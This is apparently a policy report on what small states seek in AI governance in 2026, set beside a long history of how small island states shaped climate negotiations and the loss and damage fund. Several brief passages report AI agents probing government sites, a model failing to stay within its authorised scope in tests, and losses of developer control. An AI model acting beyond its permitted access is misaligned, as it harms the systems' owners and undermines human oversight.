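Fewer small states belong to the groups that do technical or confidential work. Teo said in February that Singapore's AI safety institute takes part in joint testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is the network's only member from a small state. At the G7 in the summer of 2026, leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents. France brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. None of the five belongs to the Forum, although sharing this information would help a good deal if a small government might never notice an intruding agent on its own.

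### Nine statements from 2026

Nine statements by ministers from seven Forum countries give some idea of what small states want. Six come from one stretch of the speakers' list in Geneva on 7 July, as recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The others are Josephine Teo's remarks at a UN panel in February, Bahamian minister Sebastian Bastian's remarks in New York in September, and Vivian Balakrishnan's speech in Singapore in October. A third of the statements are Singaporean, so the sample is a better guide to the range of requests than to how common each one is.

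| Speaker | Access and capacity | A voice | Limits on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore (Teo), February | Help for all countries to use technical evidence | Inclusive talks at the UN | None, but shared testing methods |
| Maldives, July | Digital foundations and long-term training | Attention to small islands | None |
| Rwanda, July | Infrastructure, skills and finance | An equal voice for everyone | None |
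| Senegal, July | A global fund and shared computing power | None | None |
| Bahrain, July | Capacity-building, in general terms | Inclusive cooperation | A possible treaty on AI risks |
| Singapore (Teo), July | Help for each state to develop AI safely | None | None, but shared testing methods |
| Ireland, July | Capacity-building, in general terms | A hearing for all parts of society | Respect for human rights from the design stage |
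| Bahamas, September | Forecasting tools and skills | A part in designing global projects | None |
| Singapore (Balakrishnan), October | Research, talent and infrastructure | A say in the rules | Norms and guardrails agreed with companies |

All eight ministers asked for more access or capacity, or at least said that countries needed it. Senegal's minister, who spoke for a new network of AI training centres from several countries, supported the global fund for AI that Guterres has proposed. The Maldivian minister asked the countries at the frontier of AI to build it "as a bridge, not as a wall." He also wanted other governments to treat training as a long-term commitment, because digital tools can't make up for weak data and thinly staffed institutions.

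They have good reason to ask for this. More than 70% of small island developing states lack good enough data for AI, and many have no public AI strategy, according to the United Nations University's *UNU-EGOV Contributes to International Discussions on AI Governance and Sustainable Development*. Some do use AI, including Fiji to respond to disasters, Palau to plan renewable energy and Jamaica to forecast disease outbreaks.

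Bastian made a similar case based on the experience of hurricanes. He wanted better access to forecasting, satellite images and early warnings, and enough local skill to keep the systems running, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026). He suggested that Caribbean countries pool their experts while each keeps control of its own important decisions. He also wanted small islands to help design global AI projects rather than just receive the finished product. He said this on a panel with Google DeepMind, where he was the only government representative. His requests were about what AI can do for the Bahamas, not how Google should develop it.

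Larger developing countries want much the same things. In Geneva, Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance," and Pakistan's minister called for investment and a voice in writing the rules. Except where they concern the islands' remoteness and storms, the small states' requests have little to do with their size. This makes it easy for them to find allies but gives them little reason to form their own group on AI.

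### The few requests for limits

Three of the nine statements went further. Bahrain's minister said that his country, together with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh, was leading "exploratory work for initiating a study" of a global treaty on AI risks. A treaty could in principle bind the countries where developers are based, but Bahrain is several steps from proposing one. The minister also said that the initiative would respect each country's policy priorities, which could leave the United States free to continue as before.

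Ireland's minister wanted developers to build in respect for human rights from the design stage. She cited the EU's AI Act as an example of how shared rules can build trust. As an EU member, Ireland helped make that law, and it can ask others to adopt rules that its own companies already have to follow.

Balakrishnan came closest to asking for limits on frontier AI itself. In his speech on 15 October, he named the loss of human control over increasingly autonomous systems as a major risk, according to The Straits Times' *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*. He wanted his proposed compact with technology companies to include a frank assessment of the risks and common "norms and guardrails." He also said that nobody should bear the costs of technology while others keep the profits, an argument familiar to small island states from the climate talks.

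He said that company boards and chief executives make decisions about access, deployment and safeguards that affect other countries' security, and he recalled how the British East India Company had raised armies and governed territory. He added that he wasn't saying today's companies were the same, and hoped they weren't. In the accounts by CNA and The Straits Times, he named no company and no specific rule he wanted companies to follow. To show that agreement was still possible, he pointed to a UN working group on the security of information technology, which Singapore chaired from 2021 to 2025. But that group produced norms for governments, and a company has less reason to join such a compact if it can already sell almost everywhere without one.

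In Geneva in July, just before Teo spoke, the United States representative said that the Trump administration was eager to share American AI with partner countries. On security, she said that only voluntary cooperation between government and industry could keep up with the technology. So small states may well get access to AI, since American companies are keen to sell it. They seem less likely to get binding limits, and a government that hopes for another data centre may hesitate to insist on them. Bahrain's minister mentioned with some pride that his country hosts an Amazon cloud region and has moved about 85% of government computing to the cloud.

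Regional meetings might produce firmer positions than these individual statements. The Commonwealth, which has many small members, scheduled a ministerial meeting on small states for November 2026 in Antigua and Barbuda, alongside its summit. Ministers were to agree on shared positions before the heads of government met. The theme was partnerships and investment.

### What officials decide without a summit

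On the day the Geneva meeting opened, UNDP published its study of eleven countries and territories. In workshops and visits, the researchers looked for decisions officials were already making and safeguards that worked with the staff available. They did not rank the countries or recommend one set of rules for all.

Their main finding was that many of the most important decisions about AI are made outside formal policy. Procurement offices make them when they choose a product, lawyers when they agree a contract, and civil servants when they use a tool without clear guidance on who must approve it. Software updates matter too, since a ministry might test a chatbot carefully in March and find in June that the supplier has replaced the underlying model.

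The study covers only eleven places that worked with a UN programme, so it can't establish how common these problems are elsewhere. But its findings make some of the requests in Geneva look incomplete. A small state that gets more computing power and training will also sign more contracts with foreign suppliers. None of the eight ministers asked for help with the terms of those contracts, such as notice before a model changes or a duty to report incidents. A government can ask suppliers for both terms without waiting for a treaty, though a large supplier may refuse a small customer.

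### Decisions elsewhere in autumn 2026

Companies made the decisions that most changed frontier AI in 2026. In September, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also shelved the public release of its next model, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

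These changes in conduct probably made small states a little safer for a time, but small states had no part in them. OpenAI acted because of what its own agents had done, and it will decide when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In early October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force." Balakrishnan appealed for a wider compact just over two weeks after the signing, when the companies already had an agreement with the government that matters most to them.

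The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They planned to talk again by November. Small states should welcome the agreement, since a misunderstanding between the two could hurt everyone. But if an American or Chinese AI agent broke into a hospital's computers in Suriname, the channel would give Suriname no right to hear about it.

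Small European Union members such as Estonia and Malta have a way into some of these discussions that Fiji and Rwanda lack. The EU has its own panel of independent experts, who advise on enforcing the AI Act. On 9 October they held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of their models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. They also discussed whether people can still monitor what advanced models do, and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves.

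## How did small island states gain influence in the climate talks?

Small island states had a negotiating bloc before governments began drafting a climate treaty, whereas small states have none on AI. The island states founded the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) in 1990, at the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva, according to the United Nations. That December, the General Assembly set up the committee that wrote the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments signed in 1992. The convention's members meet nearly every year at the Conference of the Parties (COP).

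AOSIS is best known for the 1.5°C limit on global warming. At the end of 2009 the islands were almost alone in insisting on it. By 2018 the limit was part of a treaty, and scientists had written a major report on it at governments' request.

### A bloc without a charter

Small island states began organising in 1989, a year before they had an alliance. At a conference hosted by the Maldives in Malé, they declared that the world's nations had a "moral obligation" to stabilise and then reduce greenhouse gases, according to E-International Relations' *Climate Ideas as Drivers of Pacific Islands’ Regional Politics and Cooperation*.

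Sources differ on how many countries founded AOSIS. *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations* (Betzold, Castro and Weiler, 2012) gives 24, while *Sustaining Development in Small Islands* (Bishop, Bouhia and colleagues, 2025) gives 39. The lower figure seems more likely, since 39 is today's total and *Climate policy showdown in Berlin* gives the membership in 1995 as about 36. AOSIS (2026) spoke at the UN in June 2026 on behalf of only "37 member States", almost certainly because the Cook Islands and Niue are not UN members.

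*Why small, climate-vulnerable island states punch well above their weight* (Wilkinson and Gmeiner, 2025) points out that AOSIS has no formal charter, fixed budget or permanent secretariat. Its chair is a member state's UN ambassador, currently Palau's, who works from that country's mission in New York. It does have staff, including four people who work on climate, four on the ocean and others on subjects such as finance, law and plastic pollution. Its members together produce less than 1% of the world's economic output and less than 1% of its greenhouse gases.

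### One position in many rooms

At a COP, negotiators meet in many rooms at once, and an island delegation may have only one or two people. AOSIS members therefore divide up the subjects after agreeing on a common position. One country's delegate can follow the forest talks for the whole group while a delegate from another country follows finance.

In July 1999, the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) held a workshop to prepare for the next round of talks. EBSCO's *Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS)* describes a workshop that year with about fifty participants on the Clean Development Mechanism, under which rich countries could earn credits by paying for emission cuts in poorer ones. According to *Summary report, 14–16 July 1999* (1999) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, one speaker listed what AOSIS wanted, including deeper cuts by industrialised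 countries, a strong system for checking compliance, and money for adaptation. A delegate from Nauru or Grenada could take such a list into a meeting without waiting for instructions from home.

AOSIS members found it harder to agree as the agenda grew. Betzold and colleagues coded all written submissions that AOSIS and its members made between 1995 and 2011, counted who spoke for or against whom in the open sessions of 2007 to 2009, and drew on interviews with delegates. Until 2005, most submissions came from the group as a whole. From 2006, most members made at least one of their own, and the group's share of submissions fell.

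Some of this reflected real differences. Papua New Guinea, Guyana and Suriname have large forests and wanted payment for protecting them, while Singapore has a huge port and watched any proposal on shipping fuel. Betzold and colleagues still found that the alliance was tightly coordinated, though they acknowledged that public documents can't show what members argued about in private. Their data also measure unity, which doesn't guarantee influence.

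### Lawyers and scientists from outside

The island states made up for their small ministries by relying on outside experts. Robert Van Lierop, the first chair of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), was a New York lawyer who served as Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN. From the start, lawyers at the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development in London advised AOSIS and sat with island delegations. Ian Fry, an Australian, negotiated for Tuvalu for many years. Later, Climate Analytics, a research institute in Germany, gave delegates studies of how different levels of warming would affect their countries.

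This help mattered because climate negotiators often argue about drafting or data. A government with three climate officials can't write a protocol and check a rival's emissions figures in the same week. Outsiders could do much of that work for little or no pay, though island governments still had to decide what to ask for. Many outsiders helped because they wanted stronger climate action themselves.

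### The draft protocol of 1994

The 1992 convention set an aim for developed countries' emissions but did not bind them to specific cuts. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) wanted a protocol, a further treaty under the convention, to make such cuts binding. In September 1994 Annette des Iles, the ambassador of Trinidad and Tobago, submitted a complete draft on its behalf, which UNFCCC's *Matters Relating to Commitments* (1994) reproduces. The draft would have required each developed country to cut its carbon dioxide emissions at least 20% below their 1990 level by 2005. Targets for methane and other gases would follow, and developing countries would take on no new duties.

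Under the convention, the secretariat must circulate a proposed protocol at least six months before the conference that is to consider it. The first COP was due to open in Berlin on 28 March 1995, and the secretariat circulated the AOSIS draft on 21 September 1994, a week before the deadline. Germany, the host, submitted only elements for a protocol, in which it noted the AOSIS figure of 20% without adopting it.

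AOSIS (1995) explained that the figure came from a 1988 conference in Toronto and already had considerable political support. This made it harder to dismiss as extreme.

The draft protocol would have entered into force after 30 ratifications, and AOSIS had more than 30 members at the time. But the islands could not have used it to bind the United States or Germany, since a protocol applies only to countries that join it.

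In Berlin, Samoa asked the conference to adopt the draft, with support from several other islands, Norway and South Korea, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 March* (1995). Argentina and the Czech Republic wanted to use it and Germany's paper as starting points. India expressed concern about parts of the draft.

India, which had opposed negotiations on a protocol, then drafted a decision to start them. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that when the Group of 77 and China could not agree on that draft, India gathered 72 like-minded countries, known as the "Green Group", and this group proposed its own version. The conference ended with the Berlin Mandate, a decision to negotiate stronger commitments for developed countries for the years after 2000. Those negotiations led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set an average emissions cut of about 5% for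 developed countries by 2008 to 2012.

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) was absent from the final negotiations in Berlin. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Samoa complained that the alliance had been excluded and said the result was less clear than the AOSIS draft. The islands did not get the figure they had proposed, but submitting a draft early had helped put binding cuts on the agenda and given other governments a figure to respond to.

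India also had its own interest in the AOSIS draft. Down To Earth's *Despite Third World pressures, the Northern countries refused self-restraint* explains that India wanted industrialised countries to cut emissions first so that developing countries had room to increase theirs. The draft suited this aim because it required nothing new of India. It's hard to know whether India would have acted without the draft.

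### A reserved seat and the right to object

AOSIS had more success in Berlin in winning seats on the bureau, the small committee of national representatives that helps the COP president manage the talks. UN bodies normally fill such committees from five regional groups. The Berlin bureau had two members from each region and an eleventh, Samoa, for the small islands. Antigua and Barbuda held one of its region's seats, so AOSIS members had two of the eleven.

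Kuwait and Saudi Arabia objected to the rule that gave small island states a seat on the bureau and asked for one for the oil exporters too, but the islands kept their seat. A bureau member can't write the final text, but it learns early how the president plans to run the talks and can object while the plans can still change. The islands later won reserved seats on other climate bodies, including the boards of the Adaptation Fund and the Green Climate Fund.

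Governments in Berlin also failed to agree on voting rules and have not adopted any since. They therefore decide by consensus. A decision passes only if no party formally objects, so in principle Tuvalu can block one as easily as China can.

In practice, a small state can't count on blocking a decision by withholding its consent. At the 2010 COP in Cancún, the conference's Mexican president declared the main decisions adopted over Bolivia's objection. A threat to withhold consent is much stronger when a group might carry it out, or when overruling the country making it would embarrass the conference. The threat also works better for blocking a bad text than for getting a good one, because the other countries can do without an agreement.

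### Moral standing and allies

Small island states could embarrass other governments because the islands had done almost nothing to cause climate change and stood to lose the most from it. Rising seas threaten the existence of the Maldives, Kiribati and Tuvalu, which consist of low-lying atolls. In October 2009 the Maldivian cabinet met underwater in diving gear, and news media around the world covered the meeting. President Mohamed Nasheed told the UN Chronicle (2009) that a sea-level rise of more than 1.5 metres would kill hundreds of millions of people, a stronger claim than scientists were making.

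This argument fits AOSIS as a group better than it fits some of its members. Trinidad and Tobago, which submitted the 1994 draft, exports gas and has very high emissions per person. Moral standing also matters more to some listeners than to others. A European minister whose voters care about climate change has more reason to worry about an atoll threatened by rising seas than an oil exporter's negotiator does.

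The islands' most natural allies were the least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest states. Nine AOSIS members were also in that group in 2017 (Ourbak and Magnan, 2017, *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations*). Some delegates worked in both groups. Fry, for example, represented Tuvalu and also spoke for the least developed countries, so he could raise the same point once for Tuvalu and once for the group.

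Among rich states, the European Union was often the most sympathetic to the islands. But it preferred a 2°C limit on warming, and for a long time it gave them little help on that question.

### 1.5°C at Copenhagen

In 2008, AOSIS began to press for a limit on warming of 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, and it says it was the first to do so. Governments were then preparing for the COP in Copenhagen in December 2009, where they hoped to agree on what would follow Kyoto's first round of cuts. The difference between 1.5°C and 2°C affects how far the sea rises and how many coral reefs survive.

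As in 1994, the islands submitted a complete draft, this time for a Copenhagen Protocol. The AOSIS proposal would have brought greenhouse gases well below 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent, an ambitious target since the air already held more than 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide alone. It called for global emissions to peak by 2015 and fall to at least 85% below 1990 levels by 2050. It also required the conference to review progress periodically, and the islands later used a review to their advantage.

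Tuvalu proposed a protocol that would limit warming to 1.5°C. China, India and Saudi Arabia quickly opposed it because of its possible effect on economic growth, according to the Project 2049 Institute (2009). The dispute was awkward for the Group of 77, which had until then presented a united front against the developed countries. When the larger developing countries refused to consider the proposal, Tuvalu's delegates walked out, the Carnegie Council reported.

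The islands also became less united. Papua New Guinea concentrated on forests to the detriment of the other common aims, according to *COP 15 and Pacific Island states*. The least developed countries split as well. IIED's *COP 15* concluded that this left the small islands as the only nations still committed to the 1.5°C limit.

On the last day of the Copenhagen talks, about 25 leaders drafted the Copenhagen Accord, a short political text built around 2°C. Mark Lynas, a British writer advising the Maldives at the talks, wrote in the Guardian soon afterwards that China's representative wanted to remove the reference to 1.5°C. Mohamed Nasheed, the president of the Maldives, asked how anyone could expect his country to accept extinction, and the reference stayed, though in much weaker wording. Lynas was not neutral, but by his account the moral argument helped keep 1.5°C in the text. The Accord's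 last paragraph called for an assessment by 2015 that would consider strengthening the goal, including in relation to 1.5°C.

When the Accord reached the full conference, Tuvalu refused to accept it, as did Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan, Nicaragua and Cuba, also an AOSIS member. The Maldives urged everyone to accept it. Without consensus, the conference could only "take note" of the Accord. IDOS's *Taking a chance on a more democratic climate policy* described this resistance as the start of a new era, because the poorest countries had defied a deal that industrialised and leading developing countries supported. But withholding consent only lowered the Accord's status and did not bring the islands any closer to their 1.5°C goal.

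### The expert review of 2013 to 2015

A year later, in Cancún, governments formally adopted the 2°C goal. The islands had wanted a lower limit, but governments also set a date to review whether 2°C was strong enough, which gave the islands a chance to argue their case again.

The review included a structured expert dialogue, which ran from 2013 to 2015. In it, government delegates questioned scientists about the effects of different levels of warming. Many of the scientists came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Ourbak and Magnan credit AOSIS with getting the dialogue onto the agenda.

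Its final report, in 2015, concluded that treating 2°C as a safe "guardrail" was inadequate. The report said governments should treat 2°C as a line to defend and preferably stay well below it. It acknowledged that the science on 1.5°C was less robust but recommended pushing the line as low as possible.

The islands' procedural skill mattered most here. In Copenhagen, large emitters could dismiss 1.5°C as the demand of a few desperate countries, but by 2015 they had to dispute the outcome of a review they had agreed to. The review would have hurt the islands' case, however, if the experts had reported little difference between 1.5°C and 2°C.

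The small island states also rebuilt their alliances. In 2009, Nasheed had started a group of vulnerable countries from several regions, which grew into the Climate Vulnerable Forum. African and Asian countries that had not insisted on a 1.5°C limit in Copenhagen came to support it. By the Paris talks in December 2015, more than 100 countries supported the limit, according to Ourbak and Magnan.

### Paris and the High Ambition Coalition

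AOSIS arrived in Paris with three main demands, which it called red lines: recognition of small islands' special circumstances, an ambitious and legally binding agreement with a warming limit below 1.5°C, and a place in the agreement for loss and damage. Ministers repeated these in formal and informal meetings until the last days. The term "red lines" implied that the islands might refuse to consent, though a collapse of the talks would have hurt them more than anyone.

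Members still disagreed with one another, and the Pacific islands held separate meetings, but the group stayed united on the main points. In Energi og Klima's *What practical measures are taken to prevent escalating damage?*, a participant who presented the science to African, Caribbean and Pacific countries recalled that China or India would generally try to split off one Pacific island, but this time none broke away.

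Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, led the High Ambition Coalition. He had brought ministers together informally earlier in 2015, and the coalition went public in the second week of the conference. It included the EU and many African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, and the United States joined soon afterwards. By the Wednesday, about 100 countries had joined, according to the same participant. De Brum and the chief EU and American negotiators later entered the hall together to a standing ovation.

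Each side of the coalition gained something from the other. The islands needed the support of major emitters, which could otherwise have kept 1.5°C out of the text. The EU and the United States wanted regular reviews of national pledges and common reporting rules that would also cover China and India. These demands were harder to dismiss as pressure from rich countries when the foreign minister of an atoll nation made them too.

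Article 2 of the Paris Agreement sets the aim of holding warming to "well below 2°C" and "pursuing efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5°C". This was less than AOSIS had asked for, since governments only have to make efforts towards the lower limit. Neither limit determines any country's emissions target. Still, the 1.5°C figure had moved from the last paragraph of a political accord to a treaty's statement of purpose.

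Ourbak and Magnan describe these negotiations partly from experience, because Ourbak handled dialogue with low-lying countries for the French presidency of the conference. That role let him see things an outside researcher would miss, but it also gave him a stake in presenting the conference as one where small states were heard.

The islands then set an example by ratifying the Paris Agreement early. To enter into force, it needed ratification by at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of global emissions. Fiji ratified first, and the Marshall Islands, Palau and the Maldives soon followed. They counted toward the 55 parties but added almost nothing to the share of emissions, so the agreement also needed large emitters such as China and the United States. It entered into force in November 2016.

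### The report of 2018

In the decision that accompanied the Paris Agreement, governments invited the IPCC to write a special report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and on ways to stay within that limit. This gave the small island states a second review, this time of the 1.5°C limit they had chosen.

The small island states took a risk in asking for a report on 1.5°C of warming. Ourbak and Magnan warned in 2017 that the report might show the extra half degree between 1.5°C and 2°C doing more harm in deserts or on continents than on islands, which could have weakened the islands' claim to lead on the issue. The report might also have concluded that the 1.5°C limit was already unachievable.

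The IPCC published its report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018. It projected that 70 to 90% of warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C, and more than 99% at 2°C. Sea level would rise about ten centimetres less by 2100 at 1.5°C than at 2°C. To limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Governments and campaigners soon adopted 2050 as their target for net zero.

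At the December 2018 COP in Katowice, AOSIS and many others wanted the conference to "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The consensus rule had let Tuvalu object to the Copenhagen Accord, and it worked at least as well for these oil exporters, who could use it to block the stronger word. The conference welcomed only the report's "timely completion", which did not commit anyone to its findings.

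### How researchers explain the islands' influence

Many of the people who credit the islands with great influence took part in the talks. *The role of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS)* (Ashe, Van Lierop and Cherian, 1999), written by former AOSIS negotiators, calls the 1992 convention a "singular triumph" for the group. The negotiators knew what the islands had asked for and how the talks went, but they may have overstated the importance of their own work.

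Betzold (2010), in *Borrowing power to influence international negotiations*, assumed that power largely determines the outcome of negotiations, and argued that a weak party can borrow it from external sources. She developed a framework for identifying such strategies and used it to assess what AOSIS did between 1990 and 1997 and how well it worked. AOSIS stressed interests it shared with others, raised moral concerns and used the rules carefully. It was well prepared and often moved first. Betzold concluded that AOSIS had shaped the talks far more than its own power would suggest.

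Her study is good evidence of how AOSIS worked, but weaker evidence that its methods caused the results. If one expects countries this weak to get almost nothing, any success looks like the result of borrowed power. A stricter test would be a case where AOSIS won even though large states were indifferent or opposed. The bureau seat comes closest, because two oil exporters resisted the arrangement and no major power needed it. The Berlin Mandate is a weaker test, since India and the European governments also wanted negotiations on cuts by rich countries.

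*Small island developing states and international climate change negotiations* (Corneloup and Mol, 2014) traces three of the islands' demands from the Copenhagen talks to the final Accord: a limit of 1.5°C, funding for adaptation and a legally binding outcome. It also classifies the islands' strategies by type of leadership. Structural leadership, as the Observatoire du multilatéralisme explains, comes from material resources, which the islands lacked. Entrepreneurial leadership comes from drafting deals that others can accept.

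Corneloup and Mol found that the islands also used intellectual and environmental leadership and relied especially on moral claims. They concluded that the islands had secured a "surprisingly large part" of their agenda, mainly through coalitions with other governments and nongovernmental groups.

That conclusion seems generous. The Accord was not legally binding, and it mentioned 1.5°C only as something to consider later. It did promise money, but every developing country wanted that, and the United States and the EU had their own reasons to offer it. Comparing the islands' demands with the final text is a sound way to find out what they got, but it can't show who persuaded whom, especially when leaders settled much of the text in private.

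The graduate thesis *Charting Climate Discourses* covers 2007 to 2015, so unlike a study of Copenhagen alone, it includes the years in which support for the 1.5°C goal spread. It analyses the content of daily conference newsletters and the islands' own submissions, and credits moral leadership, vulnerability and scientific evidence with helping to bring about the goal. But newsletters mostly record what delegates said in open sessions, so they would miss a bargain struck between American and European negotiators over dinner.

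The main rival explanation is that the islands succeeded because larger states wanted the same text, or were at least willing to accept it. In Paris, the EU and the United States wanted a coalition that included poor countries, and supporting the 1.5°C goal helped them get it. Supporting the goal also asked little of them, because governments had already prepared their national pledges and the phrase "pursuing efforts" did not require them to change any.

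This explains why the larger states agreed, but not why the figure was 1.5°C. The EU had favoured 2°C since the 1990s, and the major economies had endorsed it in 2009. None of them needed a lower one to make a deal in Paris, and several had resisted one for years. Without AOSIS, Article 2 would very probably have contained only the 2°C limit, and governments would have had little reason to ask the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C.

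## What did that influence change, and what did it fail to change?

By 2018 the small island states had their 1.5°C limit in the Paris Agreement and a scientific report to support it. Greenhouse gas emissions have kept rising since, though more slowly than before. Larger states listened to the islands, took up subjects they had raised and adopted some of their wording, so the islands clearly reached the first three of the four levels of influence. The fourth, whether anyone burned less coal because of them, is much harder to establish.

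Their record on money is similar. Since 1991 the islands have also campaigned for help with loss and damage, which is climate harm that people cannot or did not prevent or adapt to. Building a sea wall is adaptation, while loss and damage includes a village having to move inland because the wall failed, or an atoll's wells turning salty.

### From an insurance pool to a fund

While governments were drafting the climate convention in 1991, Vanuatu proposed an international insurance pool on behalf of AOSIS. Industrialised countries would have had to pay into it, with half of the contributions based on the size of their economies and half on their carbon dioxide emissions. The pool would have compensated small island and low-lying coastal countries for losses from rising seas. The islands adapted the formula from a 1963 convention on nuclear accidents, under which member states share part of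 the cost of a disaster.

Governments did not adopt the pool. The 1992 convention kept only the word "insurance", in a list of actions to consider for vulnerable countries. Industrialised countries disliked the link between emitting and paying, partly because nobody could tell them how much they would eventually owe.

The phrase "loss and damage" first entered a conference decision in 2007. Six years later the COP met in Warsaw, days after Typhoon Haiyan had killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines. Developing countries walked out of a late-night session on loss and damage, and the conference ended by creating the Warsaw International Mechanism. Its executive committee was set up to collect knowledge, bring organisations together and encourage support for affected countries, but it had no money to give them.

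In Paris in 2015 the islands won a separate article on loss and damage, one of their red lines. In Article 8, governments recognise the importance of "averting, minimizing and addressing" such harm. The United States insisted on a sentence in the accompanying decision under which the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". Governments had thus accepted loss and damage as a subject but ruled out the principle behind Vanuatu's pool. When they joined the agreement, Nauru, Tuvalu and others declared that they were not giving up any rights under the international law of state responsibility.

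Countries agreed to create the fund in 2022, at the COP in Egypt. The Conversation noted that AOSIS had fought for it for over 30 years, and without that persistence the subject might have disappeared from the talks. But AOSIS had been just as persistent in 2021, when developing countries asked for a funding facility in Glasgow and got a series of discussions instead. By the 2022 talks, floods had covered large parts of Pakistan, which chaired the Group of 77 and kept more than 130 developing countries united behind the demand. The European Union dropped its opposition in the last days, on condition that the money go to particularly vulnerable countries. The islands therefore won the fund as part of a much larger group, some of whose members had far more people at risk than all the islands combined.

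Contributions are voluntary, and no formula connects them to emissions. The largest contributor is the United Arab Emirates, an oil exporter that would probably have owed nothing under Vanuatu's plan.

### What the fund has paid

The sums shrink at each step from pledge to payment. Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million* gives the pledges and contributions as of March 2026. In July, Brandon Wu of ActionAid USA put the cash received at under $500 million, according to Dawn's *Frontline communities face longer wait for funds* (2026). The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage itself provides the figures for requests and the first round of grants (FRLD, 2026).

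| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pledges from 27 countries | $822 million |
| Grant contributions | $630 million |
| Cash received by July 2026 | Under $500 million |
| Money available for the first round of grants | $342 million |
| Requests from 119 countries | $2.8 billion |
| Payments by mid-November 2026 | None |
| Implied cost of climate damage in one year | About $350 billion |

The last figure is rough. In December 2023 The Conversation reported estimates that the $700 million then pledged equalled 0.2% of the annual cost of climate destruction, which implies a cost of about $350 billion a year. Such estimates vary a lot because researchers must decide which losses to blame on climate change and how to price a graveyard or a reef. Even if the true cost were a tenth of that, the pledges would cover only about 2% of a single year's losses. In the more than two years after that estimate,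 donors added only about $120 million.

The board had expected to consider its first four projects, in Jamaica, Haiti, Nigeria and Ivory Coast, in July 2026. It put off the decision until December because it had not reviewed most of the 176 requests. Pakistan's representative on the board told Dawn that almost 100 of them had arrived on the last day, which makes the delay partly understandable. At least half the money in the first round is for SIDS and the least developed countries.

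The loss and damage fund first set money aside for Nepal, a landlocked country, rather than for an island. Floods there in August had killed at least 1,000 people, and in October the fund's board held an extraordinary meeting and provisionally approved $20 million. That is less than 1% of the estimated damage, and Nepal still had to apply formally. Georg Børsting, the fund's Norwegian co-chair, said in Agence France-Presse's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026) that he did not think the decision had set a precedent for quick payments. The fund had not yet paid out any money when he spoke.

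It took 31 years to get from Vanuatu's proposal to an agreement on a fund, and another four before the board earmarked money for anyone.

A single grant from the loss and damage fund can't exceed $20 million. That is about a third of Tuvalu's annual economic output, but it would cover very little of the nearly $9 billion in physical damage that Hurricane Melissa did to Jamaica in 2025. Paying into the fund still counts as conduct, so the islands have barely reached the fourth level on loss and damage.

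### Emissions under a 1.5°C limit

Countries emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), whose yearly *Emissions Gap Report* compares governments' plans with the Paris limits. That is about the same as in 2024, but the figures are too uncertain to show whether emissions have peaked. Average growth in emissions slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Over the past decade, emissions fell in 63 countries and rose in 124, according to Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026).

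Warming would reach 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if governments carried out their national plans in full and continued with similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they also met every net-zero promise, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.3 to 2.5°C under national plans. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reported that Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the 2026 report, attributed the worse outlook to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions data.

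The planet has already warmed by about 1.4°C above pre-industrial levels. Scientists judge the 1.5°C limit by the long-term average, but single years and months can run hotter. The first calendar year above 1.5°C was 2024, and September 2026 reached 1.63°C. UNEP now considers it unavoidable that the long-term average will pass 1.5°C too. In the best outcome it modelled, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and has roughly even odds of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. To follow that path, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% from 2025 levels by 2035, but their plans add up to a cut of 11 to 15%.

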